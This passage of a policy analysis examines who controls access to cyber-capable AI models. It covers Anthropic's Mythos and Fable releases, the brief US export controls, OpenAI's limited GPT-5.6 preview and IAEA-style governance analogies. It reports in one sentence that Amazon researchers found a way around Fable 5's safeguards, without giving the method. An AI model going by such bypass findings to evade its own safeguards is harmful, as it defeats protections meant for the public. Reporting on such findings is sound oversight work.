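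The order rules out reading its section on model releases as a basis for mandatory licences, but it leaves intact every power that agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of these powers, its control over exports, on Anthropic ten days after the order.

The order directed officials to help weaker organisations (rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities) get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, and to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. Glasswing had exposed a shortage of people to fix flaws, and these measures address it more directly than another round of access for large firms would.

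### The export controls of June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its new Mythos model with strong safeguards, to the public. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went only to Glasswing members. A week earlier Anthropic had written that it had yet to develop safeguards robust enough for a general release, so officials had reason to ask what had changed. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic answered that it had doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before the launch. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had also told the government the release date several times, and the government had not objected.

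Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan report that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

The government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, according to a source at the company. Soon after 5 p.m., the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a letter requiring a licence before Anthropic could make Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to anyone abroad or to any foreigner in the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

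#### Was Amazon the cause?

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, belonged to Glasswing and sold Claude through its cloud service. Its part in the shutdown therefore puzzled many people, and some of its employees joked that the company had "snitched". Herrera and Nolan could not determine whether Jassy expected export controls. They report that he also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of the most advanced models, including those of other laboratories.

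The call seems to have been the trigger more than the cause. At least five other companies contacted senior officials on 11 and 12 June, according to Axios. The NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Officials were also angry about Glasswing's membership. They had approved a list of 111 organisations, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of links to China. (SK Telecom, named in some news reports, denied any such link.) The administration had also been in a dispute with Anthropic for months because the company wanted its Pentagon contract to forbid using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

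Jassy's call is still an example of influence in practice, because he could put a safety concern to the Treasury Secretary on the day he raised it. A university researcher with the same evidence would not have had that access.

Anthropic thought the finding minor. It argued that weaker models already on the market could do the same things, and later published tests to support this. Katie Moussouris, who heads the company Luta Security, saw Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's reaction was out of proportion to it. But Anthropic had run the tests itself and had shown Moussouris the report. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding. Both accounts may be true, since Anthropic could have been right about the flaw and still careless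 in how it responded to officials.

#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send one without issuing a public rule, which partly explains how it could act within a day. The law firm Mayer Brown describes the two legal grounds in an analysis published on Mondaq. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Separate regulations let the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

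Neither ground clearly applies. The department had never treated an AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. Fable's users send requests to Anthropic's computers and get answers back, without receiving the model itself. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export. A bill now before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators think it lacks that power. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

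Mayer Brown accepts that the risk from foreign intelligence services has a basis in the public record, given what the models can do. That risk might support a control aimed at China or Russia, but it is a weak reason to cut off Canadians. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to have the letter struck down.

#### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", all American companies and agencies, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. It did not cover Fable 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Mythos 5 still went only to approved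 American organisations at first, so Glasswing's foreign members waited longer.

Anthropic had added a new safeguard against the technique Amazon found, which also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious failures of those safeguards, staff and computing power for joint research, and help developing a common standard for the industry. Anthropic described these commitments as partly a continuation of earlier work, but in practice they were the terms on which it got two offline models back online.

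The commitments gave the government knowledge it had lacked and gave Anthropic a role in writing the standard. Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing members to draft a common scale for rating the severity of failures in a model's safeguards. Officials may one day use that scale to decide when to intervene. Organisations that Anthropic chose to protect software would then have helped decide when the government may act against an AI company.

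### OpenAI's limited release

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI announced a "limited preview" at the government's request. It said that it had told officials which partners were taking part, and that this was not its preferred way to release models.

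The restriction lasted about two weeks. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported that general release would follow on 9 July. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official denied having given OpenAI approval, saying companies do not need it.

The official was formally right. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a company that resisted. On 13 June a person familiar with the matter had already told Axios that the letter to Anthropic created "a de-facto licensing regime". An administration official said that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government. This requirement is much closer to Senator Schiff's proposed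 approval system than to the voluntary scheme in the executive order, except that no legislature voted for it and nobody published its criteria.

### Who gets access now

Anthropic has since replaced case-by-case invitations with an application system. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved users do security work that its safeguards would otherwise block. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, which now cover models up to Mythos 5.2.

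| Tier | Main use | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

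This is a large improvement for outsiders. An independent researcher with a passport, a paid subscription and a description of her work can now apply for the lowest tier, and applicants can read most of the requirements in advance. A testing firm can qualify for the middle tier with a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a vulnerability. Applicants whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days.

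For the top tier, Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government and does not promise a date. Glasswing's existing members moved into this tier without a new review for the current models, according to an October version of *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). So an organisation that Anthropic picked in the rush of April already has a place, while a newcomer, even a better-qualified one, needs approval from both Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic also considers the laws where an applicant operates, and whether a government could force the applicant to hand over its access. These are reasonable worries, but an applicant can do nothing about them.

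Anthropic also controls which products other firms may sell using these models. A security firm that wants to use them on its clients' systems needs a separate approval for each service. Anthropic does not yet accept products that let a firm's customers instruct the model themselves. It also sells Claude Security, which competes with some of the products it has to approve. A company in that position could unintentionally favour itself by being more cautious about other firms' products than about its own.

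### Was authority checked, or only moved?

In April Anthropic decided almost entirely on its own who could use Mythos. By the end of June the government could stop a release, approve a list of users and examine a model before anyone else. This was a check on the company in the sense that someone outside it could now overrule it, which company safety frameworks do not allow. Officials could also now act on their doubts about who had access, which they had reason to question.

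But a check should also make decisions easier to examine, and this one did so only slightly. Anthropic had at least published a test for choosing members. According to the source at the company, the administration gave Anthropic no details of the threat when it set its deadline. The NSA's benchmark is secret. The government acted through a letter to one company it was already quarrelling with, on information that came partly from a firm with billions of dollars at stake. The two gatekeepers also had their own reasons to want control. Anthropic earns money from the models, and the NSA's work includes breaking into foreign computers, which undiscovered flaws make easier.

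Most of the people affected gained nothing from the transfer. ENISA had to wait on two gatekeepers instead of one. Anthropic's foreign customers lost service because of a decision that neither they nor their governments had any say in. American customers could sue, and one did, but a lawsuit takes far longer than the 18 days the controls lasted.

So authority mostly moved from a company alone to a company and part of a government. As a remedy, Anthropic now supports writing the process into law and applying it equally to every frontier developer. To be a better check, the law would have to make officials give reasons, let courts review those reasons quickly, and give an independent body, or at least allied agencies, a share in choosing who gets access. Otherwise, it would mainly make a private arrangement between the strongest actors permanent.

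### How restricted access fares on the four questions

Anthropic judged members by how many people an attack on their software could harm and by how secure the members themselves were. The later application system also uses evidence of skill, such as certificates and past work. Nobody assessed whether Anthropic was good at choosing, and the government judged models by a test that outsiders cannot see.

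Members had to protect their access and use it for defence, and they agreed to share lessons as far as they could. Anthropic committed to reporting results, but its authority was much larger than its duties, since it could admit, refuse or remove users. Since June, the US government has shared that authority at the top tier.

The project found flaws faster than any earlier effort had. Repairs were much slower where volunteers had to make them, at least until late May, and nobody can count the attacks the patches prevented. The export controls led to one improved safeguard and kept a widely used model offline for 18 days. Whether that made anyone safer depends on how serious Amazon's finding was, which the government never explained publicly.

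Large technology companies gained protection and experience, Anthropic gained customers and a part in setting standards, and the White House and the NSA gained early knowledge of new models. Smaller security firms and European agencies fell behind for some months. Competition has modestly limited Anthropic's power, because a firm it turns away can apply to OpenAI, which launched its own cyber defence programme, Daybreak, in May. But OpenAI also gave the government a say over who could use its newest model first, so both companies may refuse a firm that the government distrusts.

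## Nuclear technology: special duties and seats for the most advanced states

During the Mythos dispute, one company and one government decided who could use a dangerous technology, and other countries had to wait. Governments faced a similar imbalance over atomic energy in the 1950s, when a handful of countries had most of the reactors and all of the bombs. They wrote two rules that allocate responsibility by capability. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons, reserves seats on its board for the most advanced countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states and gives them different duties from other countries. Both rules are more than half a century old, and people who want an international agency for AI often use the IAEA as their model.

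### Seats for the most advanced

The IAEA has about 180 member countries, which meet once a year in its General Conference. A 35-member Board of Governors runs the agency between meetings, recommends its budget and, with the Conference's approval, appoints its head. Under Article VI of the IAEA's statute, each outgoing board designates "the ten members most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" for the next year. Producing uranium and other source materials counts towards being advanced. The board then adds the most advanced country in any of eight world regions that has none of the ten, which currently brings the number to 13. The Conference elects the other 22 members by region for two years. They cannot stand again immediately, while a designated country can keep its seat for as long as the board considers it advanced enough.

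The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency took effect on 29 July 1957 and gave five board seats to the states most advanced in atomic technology. An amendment adopted in 1984 set the number at ten. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) uses the agency's archives to reconstruct the arguments over board seats. Belgium, then a leading uranium producer, said that without the producers there would be no agency. India feared that a few industrial countries would dominate the board and create "a colonial situation" in the atomic age. Egypt suggested that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it.

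The table shows how many votes the reserved seats carried. The 1957 and 1963 figures include two seats for uranium producers and one for a supplier of technical assistance, which no country could hold two years in a row.

| Board from | Total seats | Reserved seats | Elected seats | Votes for a majority if all vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 23 | 13 | 10 | 12 |
| 1963 | 25 | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| 1973 | 34 | 12 | 22 | 18 |
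| 1984 | 35 | 13 | 22 | 18 |
| 1999 amendment, not in force | 43 | 18 | 25 | 22 |

In 1957 the countries in reserved seats could have outvoted everyone else, but today they would need five allies for a majority. They can still block a budget if they vote together, because it needs a two-thirds majority, or 24 of 35 votes. They have seldom formed a bloc, since the United States and the Soviet Union both held reserved seats throughout the Cold War.

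Article VI of the statute gives countries with reserved seats no extra duties. They get a vote because they are advanced, whether or not they do more than others to keep nuclear technology safe.

### Two classes of state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970, assigns duties according to a state's nuclear status. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had done. The cut-off was 18 months before the treaty opened for signature, so no country could rush to test a bomb in order to qualify.

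*The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Granoff, 2021) describes the treaty as a bargain in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a pledge from the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate disarmament. That pledge is in Article VI, which obliges every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline and no target for the number of warheads.

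Burr (2018), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, a collection of negotiating records, traces the treaty's disarmament article, which the superpowers did not volunteer, to non-nuclear countries' fear "of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". Mexico proposed amendments in September 1967. Germany, Italy and Sweden refused to make the treaty permanent, so it first ran for 25 years, which gave the countries without weapons some leverage. Those countries gave up that leverage in 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

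The duties also differ in how easily they can be checked. Inspectors can visit a non-nuclear country's reactors and measure its uranium, but they cannot measure whether a state is negotiating in good faith. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Common Responsibilities in the NPT* reports that members have pressed non-nuclear states to accept further inspections, while a special assistance programme meant to help developing countries benefit from the bargain "was always underfunded".

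### Why states accept unequal duties

Bukovansky, Clark, Eckersley and colleagues (2012), in *Special Responsibilities*, use the treaty to explain why countries that insist on being equals agree to unequal duties. All states have equal sovereign standing under international law, but a few have far more material power. Rules that ignored this difference would place the same demands on a country with thousands of warheads as on a country with none, while rules based only on power would give weaker countries little reason to consider them legitimate. Special responsibilities mediate between equal standing and unequal power by assigning more duties to powerful states in a form that others have accepted.

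Powerful states therefore cannot just declare that they have special responsibilities. Other states have to recognise the claim. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave five states an accepted legal status as possessors of nuclear weapons, and with it a claim to lead on the subject. The others gained a promise they could invoke against the five at every later conference. Both sides had a reason to sign, although the five received their status at once and could delay keeping their promise.

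The stronger party can also abuse the idea. Walt notes in *Review of Special Responsibilities* that governments sometimes claim a special responsibility to exempt a great power from norms that weaker states must follow. Requiring others to recognize the responsibility helps guard against this. Anthropic's argument that a careful company should stay at the frontier of AI would not yet meet this requirement, since the people who bear the risk have not agreed to it.

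### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the possibility that a president in the 1970s would face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed nations. In 2026 there are nine: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The difference does not measure the treaty's effect, because Kennedy was voicing a fear rather than making a careful forecast.

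CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 statistical studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The main difficulty in measuring its effect is that countries choose whether to join. A country that never wanted a bomb can easily sign, and its restraint afterwards then looks like a result of the treaty.

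Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with similar non-members. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it. Governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so the comparison may still miss what they privately wanted, but Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that this hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. The treaty probably did reduce proliferation, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

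Inspectors deserve some of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Roberts is more sceptical in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*. In four prominent cases of illicit nuclear activity, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) seemed to meet its own targets for timely detection while the cheating went on, and it detected violations only in North Korea. Countries could keep honest accounts at declared sites and do illicit work elsewhere. After discovering hidden activities in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s, the agency drew up an agreement in 1997 that gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that sign it.

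North Korea also shows that inspectors cannot stop a country from building nuclear weapons. In *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, Peh and Park argue that critics who call the case a failure overlook that the inspections exposed North Korea's violations and gave other countries a legitimate basis to respond. North Korea still left the treaty and built its weapons. Detection gives governments time and evidence, but stopping a country then depends on sanctions, diplomacy or force, which mostly come from powerful states.

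The IAEA's seats for advanced countries did not guarantee responsible conduct. India and South Africa both held seats in 1957, 1963 and 1973. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. South Africa later built nuclear weapons in secret, and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Neither country broke the treaty, since neither had joined it at the time, but the nuclear skill that qualified them for their seats also helped them build the devices.

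### What the strongest kept

The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty took effect, and the number nearly doubled to a peak of roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s. It fell after the Cold War, largely through agreements between the United States and Russia. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that 12,187 warheads remained in January 2026, more than 80% below the peak, and that the two countries held almost 86% of them.

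The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because retired ones are being dismantled. The number in military stockpiles for potential use rose by about 130 in a year, to 9,745. China's arsenal grew from about 600 warheads to 620. In 2021 Britain raised its warhead ceiling from 225 to 260 and stopped publishing its numbers. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and outsiders lost the official data that came with it. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals, including the five that promised to negotiate disarmament.

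#### Who got onto the board

Nine countries held reserved seats on the IAEA board in 1957, 1963 and 1973: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada, Japan, Australia, India and South Africa. In 1969 the United States described the board as having "11 de facto permanent members".

Other countries had to organise to get seats on the board. In 1961 the General Conference approved extra seats, partly for Africa and the Middle East, but at the same session it again failed to elect an African candidate. Britain suggested inviting two African countries to take part without a vote. Some governors called this second-class membership, but Ghana and Tunisia accepted. In 1968 a UN conference of countries without nuclear weapons noted that the new treaty would give the IAEA more work, and recommended a broader board. A reform followed in 1973 that added ten elected seats and made Africa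 a separate region. It was the non-nuclear countries' greatest success on the board, and it came when the agency needed them to cooperate with inspections.

Later attempts to add seats went much more slowly. From 1977, African, Middle Eastern and South Asian countries asked for more seats. Pakistan calculated that a country in those regions waited more than nine years on average for a seat, compared with less than six elsewhere. The United States replied that technical advancement and financial support should count alongside geography, and Niger answered that it would be absurd if regions with the main uranium producers could not make themselves heard.

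China, by contrast, got a reserved seat in 1984, the year it joined, after the board recommended adding one for it "unanimously and even without any discussion". A rule based on capability adjusts easily when a country becomes powerful, because existing members want that country in the agency. Countries that claim a seat because the agency's decisions affect them have to win a vote among members who may lose influence by agreeing.

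In 1999 the Conference finally approved enlarging the board to 43 members. The change needs acceptance by two-thirds of the member states, and by 2025, 68 of the necessary 120 had accepted it. It also requires a list assigning every member state to a region, which 90% of those voting must approve. Disputes over the list, including which region Israel belongs in, have delayed the change. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, spent about 30 years trying to join a regional group, without which it could not stand for election. It was admitted only after threatening to compete with the Philippines for a seat in 2025. Twelve countries still have no region.

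#### The 2026 review conference

The treaty's parties meet about every five years to review whether everyone is keeping the bargain. The latest four-week conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. It was the third failure in a row, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites under inspection.

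The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said no single state had blocked agreement, because he saw that states did not agree and never put the text forward. Negotiators had already weakened the text. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the last version no longer called directly on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. So even if the conference had succeeded, the two countries with the most warheads would not have faced that direct call.

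Consensus gives weak countries a veto as well as strong ones, and Iran used its veto at the latest Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. But the countries without nuclear weapons need an agreed text more, because it is their main means of pressing the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. The previous two conferences failed when the United States objected in 2015 and Russia in 2022. The EU's expert group on AI had the same problem on a small scale, because its consensus rule favoured members who wanted fewer commitments.

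### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed something like the IAEA for projects aiming at superintelligence. Above a threshold of capability or computing power, an international authority would inspect systems, require audits, and restrict how companies released them. The next month the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. The UN has since set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue among governments on AI, but neither has the power to carry out inspections.

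The proposals usually copy the IAEA's inspections but leave out its duty under its statute to spread peaceful nuclear technology, with special attention to poorer regions. The statute also allows members to supply nuclear material through the agency. An AI agency modeled on both parts would offer countries computing power, useful models and training in exchange for accepting inspection. Without that offer, most countries would gain little from joining beyond the hope that inspections make everyone safer.

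#### If the agency copied the board rule

The United States and China would clearly be among the ten most advanced countries in AI, but the rest would depend on the measure. Counting leading models would favour countries with strong laboratories. A measure based on advanced chips, the nearest equivalent to uranium, would favour Taiwan, which makes most of them, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them. Taiwan is not a member of the UN, so an agency of states might have no seat for one of the most important suppliers.

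If the ten all came from North America, Western Europe and the Far East, the regional rule would add the most advanced country from each of the other five regions, making 15 reserved seats. With 22 elected members, the board would have 37, and the 15 would need only four more votes for a majority. Africa would be guaranteed a say, which it lacks when a few companies and the White House make the decisions. But the outgoing board chooses the next ten, so the countries that led when the agency began would judge whether others had overtaken them.

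A better version would attach duties to the reserved seats. A country could hold one only while it opened its largest AI projects to inspectors and paid a larger share of the agency's costs. The agency could also publish its measure of capability and have outsiders apply it. And it should settle from the start how the board will grow as more countries join, because the IAEA's members have failed to change the size of their board since 1984.

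The treaty's cut-off date would be worse to copy. A nuclear test is a single event that other countries can detect, while AI capability increases gradually and no one model marks the point where a country becomes an AI power. A future date would push countries to race for the threshold. A past date would avoid that, as it did in 1968, but would permanently favour the countries that led on that day.

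#### Companies, copies and chips

Governments controlled the most sensitive nuclear technology in 1957, whereas companies build the leading AI models, and governments sometimes know less about them than the companies do. In an agency made up of states, the American government would hold a seat because of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can do, and might have to ask them how to vote on technical matters. Such an agency could still work. Private companies run many nuclear power plants, and inspectors visit them because the host governments have agreed to it. The IAEA's statute also forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets, a rule that AI companies would demand. But their home countries would have to legally require AI companies to admit inspectors.

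Deciding what the inspectors would count is harder. The IAEA assumes that about 8 kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb. Plutonium is hard to make and gives off radiation, and any theft leaves a shortfall in the inventory. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal it.

Chips are a better target because they are physical objects, and the largest training runs need thousands of them in one place. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, takes about 13,000 chips running for 90 days. Inspectors could find a site of that size from its power supply and purchases. But unlike the amount of plutonium in a bomb, the number of chips needed for a given capability could shrink quickly. If developers get three times as much out of each operation every year, the same capability would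 need only about 480 chips after three years, few enough for an ordinary server room.

An AI agency that counts chips would therefore work best against the largest projects and would have to keep lowering its threshold. Its inspectors would also have to judge what a model can do, and most people with the skills to do so work for the companies.

AI is also changing too quickly for governments to set up inspections as slowly as they did for nuclear technology. A UN commission spent six years arguing about how much access nuclear inspectors should have before the UN dissolved it in 1952. The IAEA opened five years later and gained its wider inspection powers only in 1997. Governments could move faster on AI by agreeing on a few narrow inspections, such as of the largest data centres, before they decide who sits on the agency's board.

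### How nuclear governance fares on the four questions

The treaty judged capability by whether a state had exploded a nuclear device before a set date, a test anyone could apply. The IAEA has never agreed on how to rank countries. In 1988 a working group tried dividing seats by membership, population, nuclear power, research, uranium production and financial contribution, and concluded that no single factor was enough. From 1995 an expert group found fair support for a list of criteria but could not agree on how to weight them. Mayhew reports no comparable attempt since, so each outgoing board still decides which states count as the most advanced.

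The strongest countries received clear authority, including votes on the IAEA board, but their duties are vague. Their duty to negotiate disarmament, for example, has no deadline or numerical target. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted specific duties that inspectors can check.

The arrangement was fairly successful at its most important task, limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Few countries have them, and the treaty probably helped. It did much less to limit the arsenals of countries that already had them, and the stockpiles available for use are growing again.

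The five nuclear-weapon states kept their weapons and gained a legal status for them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the most advanced countries kept their seats on the IAEA board. The main check on the board was the growth in elected seats from 10 to 22, while reserved seats fell from 13 to 12 in 1973 and returned to 13 when China joined. The check on the treaty's disarmament duty is a review conference that can act only by consensus, and the United States and Russia, which hold most of the warheads, have each blocked agreement at one.

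## Countries with and without a say in international AI governance

The IAEA's statute guarantees every world region at least one seat on the agency's board, but no comparable rule covers AI. In 2024 *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by an advisory body of 39 experts chosen by the UN secretary-general, examined which countries took part in a sample of seven international AI governance initiatives from outside the UN. These included the AI principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), a statement by G7 ministers, work on a Council of Europe treaty, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Seven countries were party to all seven: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 were party to none, most of them in the global South (loosely, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America).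 The other 68 UN members were party to some.

Participation has widened since then. Twenty-eight countries endorsed the Bletchley declaration. In February 2026 India held the first summit of the series in the global South, and 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its New Delhi Declaration, according to The National's *The New Delhi Declaration will help the Global South fight AI colonialism* (2026). If the UN's sample had included that declaration, the number of countries that had joined none of the sampled initiatives would have fallen from 118 to between 32 and 107, depending on how many of the 86 had not joined any of them before.

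But endorsing a declaration commits a country to very little. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, observe that developing countries have the most say in forums whose decisions bind nobody, such as the UN General Assembly, and the least where technical standards and export controls are decided. Even the one binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's, which opened for signature in September 2024, can leave a country with no control over the general-purpose models that worry people most. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), eight of the twenty governments studied had negotiated or signed the treaty, and none of them thereby took on any duty aimed at those models.

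### Who sits where

Four bodies now make up most of the international machinery for AI, and they choose their members in quite different ways.

An AI safety institute is a government office that tests AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute. In November 2024 the United States brought several of these offices together in a network. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India do not belong, nor does any Latin American country. The network has no authority over companies or its own members. In late 2025 it replaced the word "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

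The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from 37 countries, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. An independent review selected them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the UN press release *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (EIN Presswire, 2026). Their preliminary report in July 2026 warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. Maria Ressa, who chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio, told reporters that the report included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The chairs also declined to recommend policies, because they thought this would politicise the evidence. That makes the report harder for a hostile government to dismiss, but also easier to ignore, since it gives governments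 no proposals to respond to.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all 193 UN members but cannot make decisions. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). Its output was an 18-page summary in September, written by its two chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) expects the next session, in New York in May 2027, to work towards common understandings. No session after that has a mandate yet.

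China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) will have its headquarters in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Countries become members by signing the agreement, which commits the organisation to promoting cooperation and making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentions no power to inspect companies or overrule members.

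| Body | Members | Basis of selection | Powers | Output by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | 9 countries and the EU | Government with a testing office | None over others | Three joint tests, one guidance document |
| UN scientific panel | 40 individuals | Open call and review | Reports evidence | One preliminary report |
| UN Global Dialogue | 193 countries | UN membership | Discusses | One chairs' summary |
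| WAICO | 29 founding countries | Signature | Promotes cooperation | Founding agreement |

Companies sometimes get a seat at international meetings where most countries do not. According to a Brookings Institution briefing, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others to a working lunch with the G7's leaders in June 2026. It also brought in five partner countries: Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea. France included Mistral, a French start-up, but not Indonesia, which has about 280 million people.

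### The case for small groups

Testing an advanced model takes equipment that many governments do not have. For the network's pilot test in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes used Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion adjustable numbers. At two bytes each, these take up 810 gigabytes, so just loading the model takes at least eleven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Testers also need engineers who can run it properly. The UN panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

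Testers also need the company's cooperation when a model is not open. Tanner and colleagues list agreements that let the American institute test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, in addition to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A foreign government has to negotiate its own access, and the EU's cybersecurity agency waited three months for access to Mythos even after Anthropic had agreed to provide it.

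A small group can also agree faster. If each country has an independent 1% chance of rejecting a text, ten countries will all accept it about 90% of the time, but 193 countries will do so only about 14% of the time. The Center on International Cooperation says the Global Dialogue's universal membership gives it legitimacy but makes it harder to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

The difficulty of getting 193 countries to agree is an argument against requiring consensus rather than against broad membership. If they could decide by a two-thirds vote, a text that each was 99% likely to accept would almost certainly pass. Small membership does not guarantee agreement. After three years of work on a framework for companies to report on their AI safety practices, G7 ministers updated it in May 2026, but the G7 leaders' texts in June did not mention it.

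#### What the joint tests achieved

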